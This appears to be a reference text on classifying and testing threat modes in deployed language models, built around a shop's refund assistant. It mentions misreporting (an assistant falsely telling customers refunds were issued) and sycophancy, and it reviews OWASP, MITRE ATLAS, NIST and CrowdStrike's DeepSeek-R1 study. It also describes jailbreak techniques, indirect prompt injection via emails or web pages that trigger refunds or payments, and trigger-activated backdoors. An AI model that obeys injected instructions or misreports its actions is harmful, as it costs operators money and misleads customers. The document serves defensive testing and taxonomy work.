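# Classifying and Detecting Threat Modes in Deployed Language Models

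## Threat modes, deployed language models and three ways of testing them

A language model is a program that repeatedly predicts the next piece of text to write answers, summaries, code or commands for other software. It is deployed once an organisation puts it to work for real users, usually inside a larger application. A threat mode is a recurring way in which a deployed language model, or the system around it, can cause harm. Threat modes can be emergent, arising unintentionally from training or use, or deliberately designed by a developer, a deployer or someone who tampered with the model. Much of the method for finding them comes from computer security, where testers run programs that check a machine against a list of known faults, but that method only partly carries over to language models.

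### The parts of a deployed system

An online shop might use an assistant that chats with customers, looks up order records, reads the shop's incoming email and issues refunds. The shop rents the underlying model from a provider rather than training its own, and sends it text over an API, the interface through which one program calls another. The shop writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user sends a message. These instructions include discussing an order only with the customer who placed it and refunding only orders that qualify under the returns policy.

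*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of such an application into eight stages. A customer's complaint to a shop about a broken kettle would pass through all of them. The message goes to the client, an ordinary program that coordinates the rest. The client checks which tools are available, then sends the model a prompt containing the system prompt, the message and a description of the tools. The application may also fetch documents, such as the returns policy, and add them to the prompt. The model replies with a plan to look up the order and then refund it. The client runs those tools, puts the results into another prompt, gets a final answer from the model and shows it to the customer. The middle stages can repeat several times. The model only writes the refund request, and ordinary software carries it out, so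 the shop can add a check before any money moves.

Many deployments also have filters and logs. Filters are separate classifiers that block some inputs or outputs. Logs record prompts, replies and tool calls so that staff can reconstruct what happened.

Any of these parts can change after launch without the customers, or even the shop, knowing. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) distinguish changes to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), to the system around it, such as a new system prompt, filter or tool, and to the surface where users interact with it, such as a swap of models mid-conversation. They call a change a "silent update" if it materially affects behaviour without public disclosure. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, and none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model now in use is the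 one in the published safety evaluation. All nine offered versioned model names, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently points to. One rater scored the companies using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author checked the evidence. The scores measure how much the companies disclose, not how often their models change.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months. It tracked the probabilities that each model assigned to a single token (a word or part of one) and found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. The changes remain suspected because the providers confirmed little. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

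Changes outside the model can affect how a deployed system behaves. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about the company's coding assistant to three such changes: a lower default for how much it reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that limited the length of its replies. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The problems affected quality, not security, and Anthropic had told users about the first change. Still, anyone who tested only the bare model over the API would have missed all three.

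### What the shop's assistant can reach, and whom it can harm

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security consultancy NCC Group, recommends treating the model itself as a potential attacker and denying it anything one would deny an attacker. Under this approach, the assistant's permissions indicate what harm the assistant could do.

| What the assistant can reach | What could go wrong | Who bears the harm |
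|---|---|---|
| The chat window | It invents a returns policy, or writes a convincing scam message for a user who asks for one | The customer who relies on the answer; strangers who receive the scam |
| Order records | It tells one customer what another bought and where they live | The customer whose record it is |
| Incoming email | A sentence in a stranger's message changes what it does next | The shop, and any customer whose case it is handling |
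| The refund function | It pays out on orders that do not qualify, or turns down a refund that the shop owes | The shop; the customer who should have had the money |
| Help pages and returns policy | Someone alters a page and the assistant repeats the altered text | Every customer who asks about it |

The email and refund rows are more dangerous in combination, because anyone who knows the shop's address can write to it, and the assistant that reads the message can also issue refunds. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the worst case as whatever would happen if an attacker had direct access to the tools. He recommends that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison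 and Baibhav Bista. The shop's assistant breaks this rule because it is designed to keep its refund access while reading email from anyone.

### Threat mode, vulnerability, harm and incident

Language models sometimes obey instructions in text that they should only read, a threat mode that recurs across many products. A vulnerability is a specific weakness that a repeatable input or condition can trigger. For example, an email worded as a note from the returns department gets a shop's AI assistant to refund an order that does not qualify. Harm is the resulting damage, here the money the shop loses. An incident is a particular event in which damage occurs or nearly occurs, such as a weekend when a fraudster sends the email forty times and the shop pays thirty refunds.

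A tester can find a vulnerability before any incident, and harm can occur without an attacker, as when a customer pays to return goods because the assistant invented a policy. A vulnerability is known once someone has recorded it well enough for others to test for it. Conventional software security similarly distinguishes types of weakness from particular vulnerabilities. In a 2020 report, the US standards institute NIST describes two catalogues, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which gives identifiers to types of weakness, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which lists known vulnerabilities.

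Many of the weaknesses in an application of this kind have nothing to do with the model. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used with language models. Five security researchers reviewed them by hand and judged that only 41 needed a model to take part in the attack. In one of these, an attacker could induce an agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling tools) to write a malicious expression, which the surrounding program then executed. Another 75 affected systems that contained a language model but could be exploited without it, for instance by getting a program to load a malicious model file. An ordinary software scanner is the right tool for most of the collection. Just over half of the 41 are rated "critical". Because the collection covers published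 records for open-source components, it doesn't show how common weaknesses are in the models themselves.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection, backdoors and access

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. The attacker is the user, who might ask the shop's assistant to play a character who has no rules and then to write the scam message. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists role-play as a common technique, along with telling the model not to refuse and encoding the request in a form the model can decode but its safety training may not have covered.

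In prompt injection, the attacker may never use the chat window. The model reads instructions placed in other material and follows them as if they came from its user or operator. Zhang and colleagues describe a product-review page with hidden text that says the user has authorised a tip and tells the agent to call the payment tool. Similar text could be used to obtain a refund from the shop. In another of their examples, an agent searching a mailbox finds a message that claims the search failed and asks it to delete a folder. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" more broadly, to also cover a user who types instructions meant to override the system prompt.

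A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A tampered model might handle refund requests correctly for months, then approve any request that contains a certain odd phrase. NIST cites research in which backdoors persisted after later users trained the model further for their own purposes, and after additional safety training.

What a tester can learn about any of these depends on their access to the model. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access can also inspect the weights and the model's internal activity. The shop has black-box access to its rented model, though it can read its own system prompt, tool code and logs. The model's provider has white-box access. Some kinds of access fall in between, such as an API that returns the probability of each token along with the text.

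### Scanning, red teaming and auditing

A scan checks for known faults by automatically running many probes and detectors against one target. The target is the model or complete application under test. A probe is an input, or a set of inputs, written to trigger one vulnerability, and a detector is the rule or model that determines whether the probe succeeded. For example, the shop could write twenty versions of the false returns-department email as a probe. Its detector could check whether the assistant called the refund function. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the detector counts as successful.

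In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and search, without a fixed list, for whatever else can go wrong. NIST's definition expressly includes unforeseen behaviour among the things they look for. A red teamer at the shop might start from the false email, notice that the assistant also trusts the delivery notes in an order record, and find a fault that nobody had written down.

In an audit, someone independent of the party being assessed checks whether the system, and often the organisation running it, meets criteria set out beforehand. For the shop, one criterion could be that staff retest the assistant after every change to the system prompt. An auditor can use scan results and red-team reports as evidence, but would need the shop's records to confirm that staff had done this retesting.

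Published work does not distinguish between these terms. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) presents a scanner whose name stands for "Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit", and also describes using it to audit a model.

### How far the comparison with software scanners holds

A conventional vulnerability scanner identifies the operating system and main applications on a machine and looks them up in a database of known vulnerabilities. It can also send attack patterns and compare the machine's responses with the signatures of known faults. NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* describes both procedures. Scanning a language model is modeled on the second.

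It also inherits the weaknesses. NIST warned that scanners depend on a regularly updated store of signatures, report faults that do not exist, miss real ones, and may rate several faults as minor even though they are dangerous in combination. A scanner could make this last mistake if it tested the shop's email reading and its refund function separately.

Other difficulties are new. A software scanner can often rely on a version number, because companies that build on someone else's code normally receive numbered releases and choose when to adopt them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with rented language models, whose weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure can change while the address stays the same. A scanner may therefore have no reliable version number to check, and last month's scan may describe a different system.

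Outputs also vary between runs, because a model usually draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed. If an email wins a refund one time in twenty, a single test has a 95% chance of missing it, and the tester may record the assistant as safe. Providers offer settings that reduce the variation, but as Abraham and Bucknall point out, these work only within a fixed version of the model and do not guarantee that the version will stay available.

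Deciding whether an attack succeeded also requires interpreting the model's reply, whereas a version number is simply on the list or not. The assistant may write "I have refunded your order" without having called the refund function, or decline to give out an address and mention the street two sentences later. Derczynski and colleagues stress that what constitutes a failure also depends on context. For example, an assistant can properly read an address back to the customer who lives there, but reading it to anyone else is a leak. Someone has to build that judgement into the detector, and two detectors can disagree about the same reply. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) examines how this affects reported success rates.

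Prompt injection differs most from SQL injection in how well it can be fixed. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a website's form field and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C argues that a language model offers no such separation, since instructions and data reach it as one stream of tokens. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. His argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof, and he grants that training a model to prioritise its real instructions, or marking outside text as data, can make attacks harder. He is more critical of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword the request endlessly.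 If the shop filters out the one email that its scan caught, a reworded version could still get through.

The code around the model is easier to fix, though not always easy. All 41 of the model-dependent vulnerabilities that Ma and colleagues studied have a patch. But the automated repair agents they tested fixed these vulnerabilities less often than they fixed conventional ones, and many of the agents' patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests but not both. For the shop, the most useful repair is probably a check inside the refund function that rejects any order outside the returns policy, whatever the model has written. This would stop the false email from causing improper refunds, however it is reworded. The assistant would still treat the email as true, and the check would not protect against a different email requesting a customer's address.

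## Classifying threat modes by domain

Testers group threat modes partly to see which groups they have not yet tested. Many published schemes group them by domain but define domains differently. A domain can be a kind of harm, a weak part of the application, an attack technique, or a stage in the model's life cycle. An email that tricks a shop's AI assistant into paying a false refund therefore gets a different label in each scheme, and each label suggests a different test.

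### Kinds of harm: the MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and placed 1,506 of them in a taxonomy of seven domains and 24 subdomains, organised by the harm or hazard involved. The rest lacked detail or did not fit their definition of a risk. To build the taxonomy, they started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, then repeatedly tried to place risks in it and changed the categories where something did not fit.

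| Domain | An example at the shop |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | The assistant resolves complaints less often for customers who write in a second language |
| Privacy and security | It gives one customer another's address |
| Misinformation | It invents a returns policy |
| Malicious actors and misuse | A user gets it to write a scam message |
| Human-computer interaction | A customer relies on its advice and misses a legal deadline |
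| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | The shop dismisses the staff who used to answer customers |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | It miscounts the days since delivery and refuses a refund that the shop owes |

The Repository is partly a response to inconsistent vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking sensitive training data or to freedom from government surveillance, and the two call for different tests. They found that the average framework covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 20. A company that takes its test plan from a single framework will probably miss several kinds of harm. Only 7% of the frameworks included risks from AI agents interacting with each other. Those risks would concern the shop if its assistant started negotiating returns with a supplier's assistant.

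A domain does not specify how the harm came about, for which the Repository has a separate causal taxonomy. It also gives no likelihood or severity. Anyone recording a subdomain should write out its name as well as its number, because fraud is 4.3 in the paper but 4.2 on the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

### Weak parts of the application: the OWASP lists

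OWASP, a non-profit foundation that works on software security, publishes ranked lists of the ten risks it considers most serious for a given type of software. OWASP (2026) issued the current list for language-model applications in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, meaning more tools, permissions or independence than the job requires
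4. Supply chain risks, such as a compromised component
5. Data and model poisoning, or tampering with what the model learns from
6. Unbounded consumption, in which requests run up costs or exhaust the service
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure, such as leaking the system prompt or the descriptions of tools
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the store from which an application retrieves documents
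10. Improper output handling, in which other software uses the model's text without checking it

Many of these categories correspond to a part of the application that a developer can fix. But the list mixes methods of attack, such as prompt injection, with results, such as misinformation, which may involve no attacker.

According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, a vote among practitioners accounts for three-quarters of the OWASP ranking. The remaining quarter comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On the incident data alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, says this is because teams defend against it so heavily that fewer successful attacks reach a public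 database.

That may be right, but poor recording would produce the same low count. When an email fools a shop's assistant, the incident happens in a private deployment, and the shop has little reason to publish it. Ma and colleagues' collection of published vulnerabilities has the same gap. The discrepancy is reversed for misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom but which is near the top in the incident data. The ranks are a reasonable guide to what practitioners worry about, but weak evidence of how often each fault occurs.

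OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agentic applications in December 2025. Invicti explains that the language-model list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools, memory and effects on other systems. The shop's assistant can issue refunds, so the shop needs both. Giskard (2025) lists the ten agentic categories:

- agent goal hijack
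- tool misuse and exploitation
- identity and privilege abuse
- agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

In a goal hijack, malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do. OWASP's example is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts got an AI assistant to leak data silently. Tool misuse is broader because it can happen without an attacker. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges, and poisoned inputs among the causes.

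### Techniques and stages: MITRE ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. ATLAS organises attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at a given step of the attack) and technique (how the attacker achieves it). For example, gaining initial access to a system is a tactic, and prompt injection is one technique for doing so.

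MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* entry covers both direct and indirect injection. The *Indirect* entry describes possible sources of the hidden text, such as databases and websites, and the shop's inbox is another. The *AI Agent Tool Invocation* entry covers attackers who use their access to an agent to run its tools, including tools they could not reach directly.

ATLAS changes quickly. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 techniques in the November 2025 version, up from 66 the month before. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and that one collaboration with companies contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. Technique names change too. AML.T0053, now "AI Agent Tool Invocation", appears as "LLM Plugin Compromise" in a September 2025 table from the networking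 company Cisco. Testers should therefore record the ATLAS version with each label.

Each technique also has a maturity level, which indicates how much evidence there is that it works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the level "feasible" as shown to work in a research or academic setting. A tester with little time could filter for techniques with stronger evidence, but might miss a new attack that nobody has yet used outside a laboratory.

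NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning covers many of the same attacks but classifies them by several properties, including the stage of the model's life when the attack happens and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Poisoning the training data happens before deployment, for instance, while indirect prompt injection happens when the model is in use. The stage helps determine who can investigate. The shop can test its own assistant with hostile emails, but only the provider can inspect the model's training data.

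### Security and safety

ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy both cover security, which means protecting a system from attackers. Safety concerns the harm a system does, whether or not anyone attacks it. Suppose the assistant misreads the returns policy and refunds an order that is a week too old. The shop loses as much as it would to a fraudster's email, but ATLAS has no technique for this because there is no adversary. In the Repository, the error fits under lack of capability or robustness. It could also count as excessive agency on the OWASP list, since Infosecurity Magazine's description of that category includes damaging actions that follow from unexpected or ambiguous outputs.

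The shop could miss this error altogether if it organises its tests only by attack. With tests organised only by harm, it could record an improper refund without noticing that a stranger can cause more at will.

Cisco has tried two ways of classifying security and safety threats together. Its older taxonomy, the source of the September 2025 table, labels each threat as security, safety, privacy or relevancy and maps most of them to OWASP and ATLAS categories. Some of the mappings fit poorly. The table assigns hate speech, self-harm and environmental harm to OWASP's prompt injection category, although a model can produce hate speech without prompt injection. A tester who relied on the mapping might test only adversarial prompts and never check what the model writes to an ordinary angry customer.

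*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) introduced the newer framework in December 2025. It covers harmful or deceptive outputs as well as poisoned data, supply-chain tampering and prompt injection. According to Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* page, the framework classifies threats by the attacker's objective and technique. This works well for harmful content that someone is trying to obtain, such as the scam message, but the misread returns policy is harder to place because no one was trying to cause it.

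*A double-edged bleeding edge*, from the security company Sophos, mainly distinguishes malicious use of AI from malicious targeting of AI. It divides malicious use by how much the AI does. The AI may produce something that a person then deploys, assist while an attack is running, or carry out most of the attack itself. The scheme covers two kinds of attack rather than both safety and security, so it leaves out accidents. It is most useful for counting incidents. Sophos argues that a statistic on "AI-related incidents" means little if it combines phishing emails that a chatbot wrote with coding agents that installed compromised software, since the two call for different defences.

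Sophos's two categories can still overlap. A fraudster might use a chatbot to write the email that deceives the shop's assistant, which is both malicious use and targeting. Sophos also places the hijacking of a workflow powered by a language model under malicious use, even though the workflow is itself under attack.

### One email under four schemes

Suppose a customer sends the shop an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant reads it and pays a refund the shop does not owe.

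| Scheme | Label | What it tells a tester | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks, or arguably fraud | An outsider can manipulate the system and cause a loss | The email and the refund function |
| OWASP lists | Prompt injection and excessive agency; on the agentic list, agent goal hijack and tool misuse | Test what the assistant obeys, and also what its permissions allow | The order of the attacker's steps |
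| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), then AI agent tool invocation (AML.T0053) | Reproduce the two steps in sequence | Whether the refund broke the returns policy, and who lost money |
| NIST taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection, against a model already in use | Probe the running application with material that an outsider could supply | The shop's own tools and refund rules |

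The ATLAS labels come closest to a test procedure. The OWASP labels are more useful for repairs, because "excessive agency" points the developer to the refund function as well as the model. A filter that blocks the email would address only the injection, while a limit on refunds would also reduce the damage from a different email or an honest mistake.

The labels in all four describe threat modes rather than specific vulnerabilities, so the tester still has to write the email and decide what counts as success.

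### What makes a scheme usable

Overlapping categories cause double counting. If one employee files the email under prompt injection and another files it under excessive agency, the shop may count one fault as two. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains overlap, so they place each risk in the single most relevant category. The shop could likewise give each fault one primary label for counting and any number of secondary labels for searching.

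A scheme also needs a place for every threat mode within its scope. The Repository's domains accommodated 87% of the extracted risks, but this is weaker evidence of coverage than it seems, because Slattery and colleagues revised the categories until the relevant risks fitted. A harder test would be to classify new incidents that weren't used to build the scheme. OWASP's top-ten lists aren't meant to be complete, and a risk they leave out can still cost the shop money.

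People working separately should assign the same label to the same fault. Slattery and colleagues have not tested this with coders outside their own team. A single reviewer coded each risk, with team discussion where relevant. The agreement figures in their paper, 91% and 100%, are for decisions about which documents to include, so they are not evidence that two people would classify the refund email alike.

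The shop could measure agreement on its own records. Simple percentages can be misleading, because two people who both use one label most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Suppose two coders sort 50 faults into "security" and "safety". Each labels 35 as security, and they agree on 40 of the 50. Then pₒ is 0.80, pₑ is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and κ is about 0.52, meaning they achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The ten disagreements would probably show which definitions need rewriting.

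A category is also more useful for automated testing if testers can turn it into a probe and a detector. Privacy leaks are fairly straightforward because the probe can be a request for another customer's address, and the detector can search the reply for that address. Detecting misinformation requires a correct answer for comparison, such as the shop's actual returns policy. To test for unbounded consumption, testers can send requests that require a lot of computation, then measure the resources used. Testing for supply chain risks mostly requires inspecting the software components, which can't be done by sending messages to the assistant. Prompts are even less able to reveal the risks in the Repository's subdomains for governance failure and competition between AI developers.

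ATLAS does well by this standard, since many of its techniques are things a tester can attempt. Cunningham and Dotter describe work on scripts that reproduce prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and let the user choose the model. But a single probe may not be enough to test for some ATLAS techniques. Sophos notes that attacks such as copying a model through repeated queries often look like normal activity until someone measures the pattern of queries over time.

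### Choosing a scheme

The best scheme depends on the decision it supports. When the shop is deciding what its assistant may do, the Repository is the best starting point because it includes harms that involve no attacker. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. The shop can mark those that no probe can test, such as environmental harm, and assign them to a person.

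Developers who need to know what to repair will get more from the OWASP lists. A security team that wants to reproduce an attack, or describe one to another company, should use ATLAS. NIST's taxonomy is useful for defining terms in a contract or test plan and for stating the access and knowledge the tester assumes an attacker has. Sophos intends its two categories for use during an incident, when staff may have only a few minutes to choose a label, with a more detailed ATLAS classification to follow. Cisco's newer framework may suit a company that wants one team to handle both harmful content and attacks, if the team adds its own category for errors that involve no attacker.

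The shop could label each probe in its scans with an ATLAS technique and a Repository subdomain. The technique would identify what the probe attempts, and the subdomain would identify the harm that would follow if the probe succeeded. A probe for accidental errors would have a subdomain but no technique. Grouping the results by subdomain would show, for example, that the shop had forty probes for security attacks and none for misinformation.

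Some mappings between schemes already exist. Invicti reports that an appendix to the 2026 OWASP list maps the list's ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, and gives the version of each. The shop should still check any mapping against its own cases before relying on it, as Cisco's placement of hate speech under prompt injection shows.

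## Classifying threat modes by origin: emergent or deliberately designed

The same harmful behaviour can have different origins. A shop's AI assistant might push the shop's own brand of kettle because the model learned to do so from advertising copy in its training data, or because someone in marketing added an instruction to the system prompt. Customers would see the same reply either way, but the shop can delete the instruction, while it can't change what the model learned from.

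### From Yampolskiy's matrix to entity, intent and timing

Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts AI systems by how they became dangerous and whether this happened before or after deployment. The examples here are his.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer sabotages the software, or someone trains it on unsafe data | A hacker reverses the system's objective, so that it tries to cause cancer instead of curing it |
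| By mistake | The designers give it goals that conflict with human values | It misunderstands a command, or a user gives one without thinking it through |
| Environment | People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
| Independently | A system that improves itself develops goals of its own | A more advanced one removes the safeguards its designers added |

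Yampolskiy was mostly writing about hypothetical systems far more capable than a shop's AI assistant, and some cells in his taxonomy contain little that a tester can check. He considered deliberate design the most dangerous cause because a malicious designer can include every other kind of fault. He also acknowledged that problems can enter at both stages and that most fit several categories.

Slattery and colleagues used this matrix as the starting point for the AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy. They first split his causes into two variables: whether the cause was internal or external to the system, and whether it was intentional. "On purpose" became external and intentional, "by mistake" became external and unintentional, and "independently" became internal and unintentional. When they applied these variables to risks from the literature, "cause" proved too broad, because intent and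 timing also seemed to be part of a risk's cause. They replaced it with "actor", then with "entity" after an expert pointed out that a tool such as a gun can be involved in harm without being an actor. They also reduced each variable to two main options and an "other".

| Variable | Option | Definition | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk | 38% |
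| | AI | An AI system's decision or action causes the risk | 42% |
| | Other | The risk comes from humans and AI interacting, or its source is unclear | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Other | The description leaves the intent unclear | 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment | 13% |
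| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment | 62% |
| | Other | The risk occurs at both stages, or at an unspecified time | 25% |

The coders classified each risk by its original description rather than investigating its cause. The shares therefore reflect what researchers write about, not how often each kind of harm happens. The most common combination, at 18%, was a human causing harm intentionally after deployment.

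The same codes are also used to classify reports of real events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which automatically classifies reports from a public collection, lists 51% of incidents as intentionally caused and 2% as pre-deployment. The collection's own site, the AI Incident Database, lists 416 of 988 incidents (42%) as intentional, using an automated classification that covers fewer incidents. Part of the gap may be due to the dates covered, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

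Neither figure measures how often developers plant harmful behaviour in their models. The largest group of incidents in the tracker involves malicious actors, mostly committing fraud, and the most common purpose of the AI systems in the reports is generating deepfake videos. A fraudster who fakes a video of someone's boss acts intentionally, but the software works as it normally does. Reporting is also voluntary, so the incidents are not a representative sample.

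Automated coding is probably not the main problem with these numbers. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts coded ten incidents independently and then agreed on final answers. All eight language models tested matched the final causal codes more often than the experts had initially matched each other. The sample was small, and the result only shows that models can read the reports about as consistently as people do. The reports may still be wrong about the cause.

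### Why intent is not the same as origin

The Repository's intent variable concerns the act or decision that leads to harm. Whether a threat mode is emergent or deliberately designed depends on how the behaviour got into the system, so the two classifications can differ.

Suppose the model behind the shop's assistant learned in training that closing complaints quickly earned high scores. It now tells customers that their refunds are on the way when it hasn't issued any. The model deceives customers to reach a goal, so a coder could reasonably choose "AI" and "intentional". But nobody gave it that goal, so the behaviour is emergent. Slattery and colleagues chose "AI" and "intentional" for 51% of the risks in their subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals, and "AI" and "unintentional" for only 6%. In the first version of their taxonomy, however, they had counted systems that became dangerous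 independently as unintentional.

In a jailbreak, the user deliberately exploits a weakness that nobody planted, for example to get the assistant to write a scam message. The Repository similarly codes 69% of the risks in its subdomain for attacks on AI systems as "human" and "intentional", although most developers would want to remove the weaknesses involved.

Suppose a shop manager adds "avoid unnecessary refunds" to an assistant's system prompt to reduce goodwill payments, and the assistant starts turning down refunds that the shop owes. The manager chose the instruction but did not intend this result, so the behaviour is emergent. If the manager had wanted customers to give up on valid claims, the same behaviour would be deliberately designed. The classification depends on whether someone intended the harmful behaviour, rather than the change that led to it, because almost everything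 a model does follows from someone's deliberate action.

### Two questions for sorting threat modes

A tester can sort most threat modes with two questions:

1. Did someone put the behaviour there on purpose, and if so, was it the developer, the deployer or someone who tampered with the system?
2. Does harm require someone to exploit the behaviour, or can it happen in ordinary use?

The answers give four cells. The grid is original to this reference and does not come from the Repository or any standard.

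| | Harm can happen in ordinary use | Harm requires someone to exploit the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergent** | Sycophancy | Prompt injection |
| **Deliberately designed** | Covert product promotion | Backdoor |

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it can cause harm even when neither the user nor the model is attacking anything. For example, a customer insists that the shop accepts returns for sixty days, the assistant agrees, and the customer misses the real deadline.

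Prompt injection requires an attacker, such as a stranger who gets a refund by sending a false email. The attacker writes the email deliberately, but nobody trained the model to obey emails from strangers.

Covert product promotion would occur if the shop told its assistant to recommend the shop's own brand and present this as impartial advice. Every customer who asked for a recommendation could lose out. A backdoor is also deliberate, but it usually causes no harm until someone who knows the trigger, such as the person who planted it, uses that trigger. In the shop's case, that person would send a refund request containing the odd phrase.

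Some threat modes belong in more than one cell. A fraudster who notices that insisting works on the assistant can exploit its sycophancy, so the shop needs probes for both honest and dishonest customers. A backdoor can also cause harm in ordinary use if its trigger is something innocent people write, such as a postcode or the name of a religious group.

### The DeepSeek-R1 code case

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote less secure code when its prompt mentioned groups or places that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike's researchers ran the published weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not have affected the results (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025).

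The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories. They left the tasks unchanged and varied the system prompt by adding a phrase irrelevant to the code, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tested 121 versions of the system prompt, including one with nothing added, and ran each task five times with each version, or 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model scored the answers for vulnerability from 1 to 5. To check this judge, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 of the answers by hand, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

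R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when nothing was added to the prompt. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, a relative increase of about 43%. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code for prompts that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic group.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these refusals, R1 planned the answer in detail in its reasoning, then replied that it could not help.

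The finding on refusals is fairly solid because they are easy to recognise and far more frequent than in the other models. The evidence on code security is weaker. CrowdStrike gives an exact rate for only one of the 120 altered prompts, and Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked an especially bad one.

A rough calculation supports his suspicion. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, and all the answers are independent, a gap of 8.2 points or more would appear by chance about 3% of the time. That would be reasonable evidence for a single comparison chosen in advance. But with 120 comparisons, three or four would probably show a gap this large even if the added words had no effect. CrowdStrike says several differences were statistically significant, but it doesn't say which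 test it used or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

The judge is another possible source of error. It was wrong about 9% of the time, which is similar to the size of the effect. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference, but a judge that was harsher on code that mentioned Tibet could create a false one.

An attempt to replicate the result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, an online forum post by gersonkroiz, describes testing two of the trigger phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. A language-model judge found no noticeable difference, whether it scored answers from 1 to 5 or answered yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. An existing security benchmark that uses static analysis (software that looks for code patterns associated with known flaws) also showed no noticeable difference on 282 samples.

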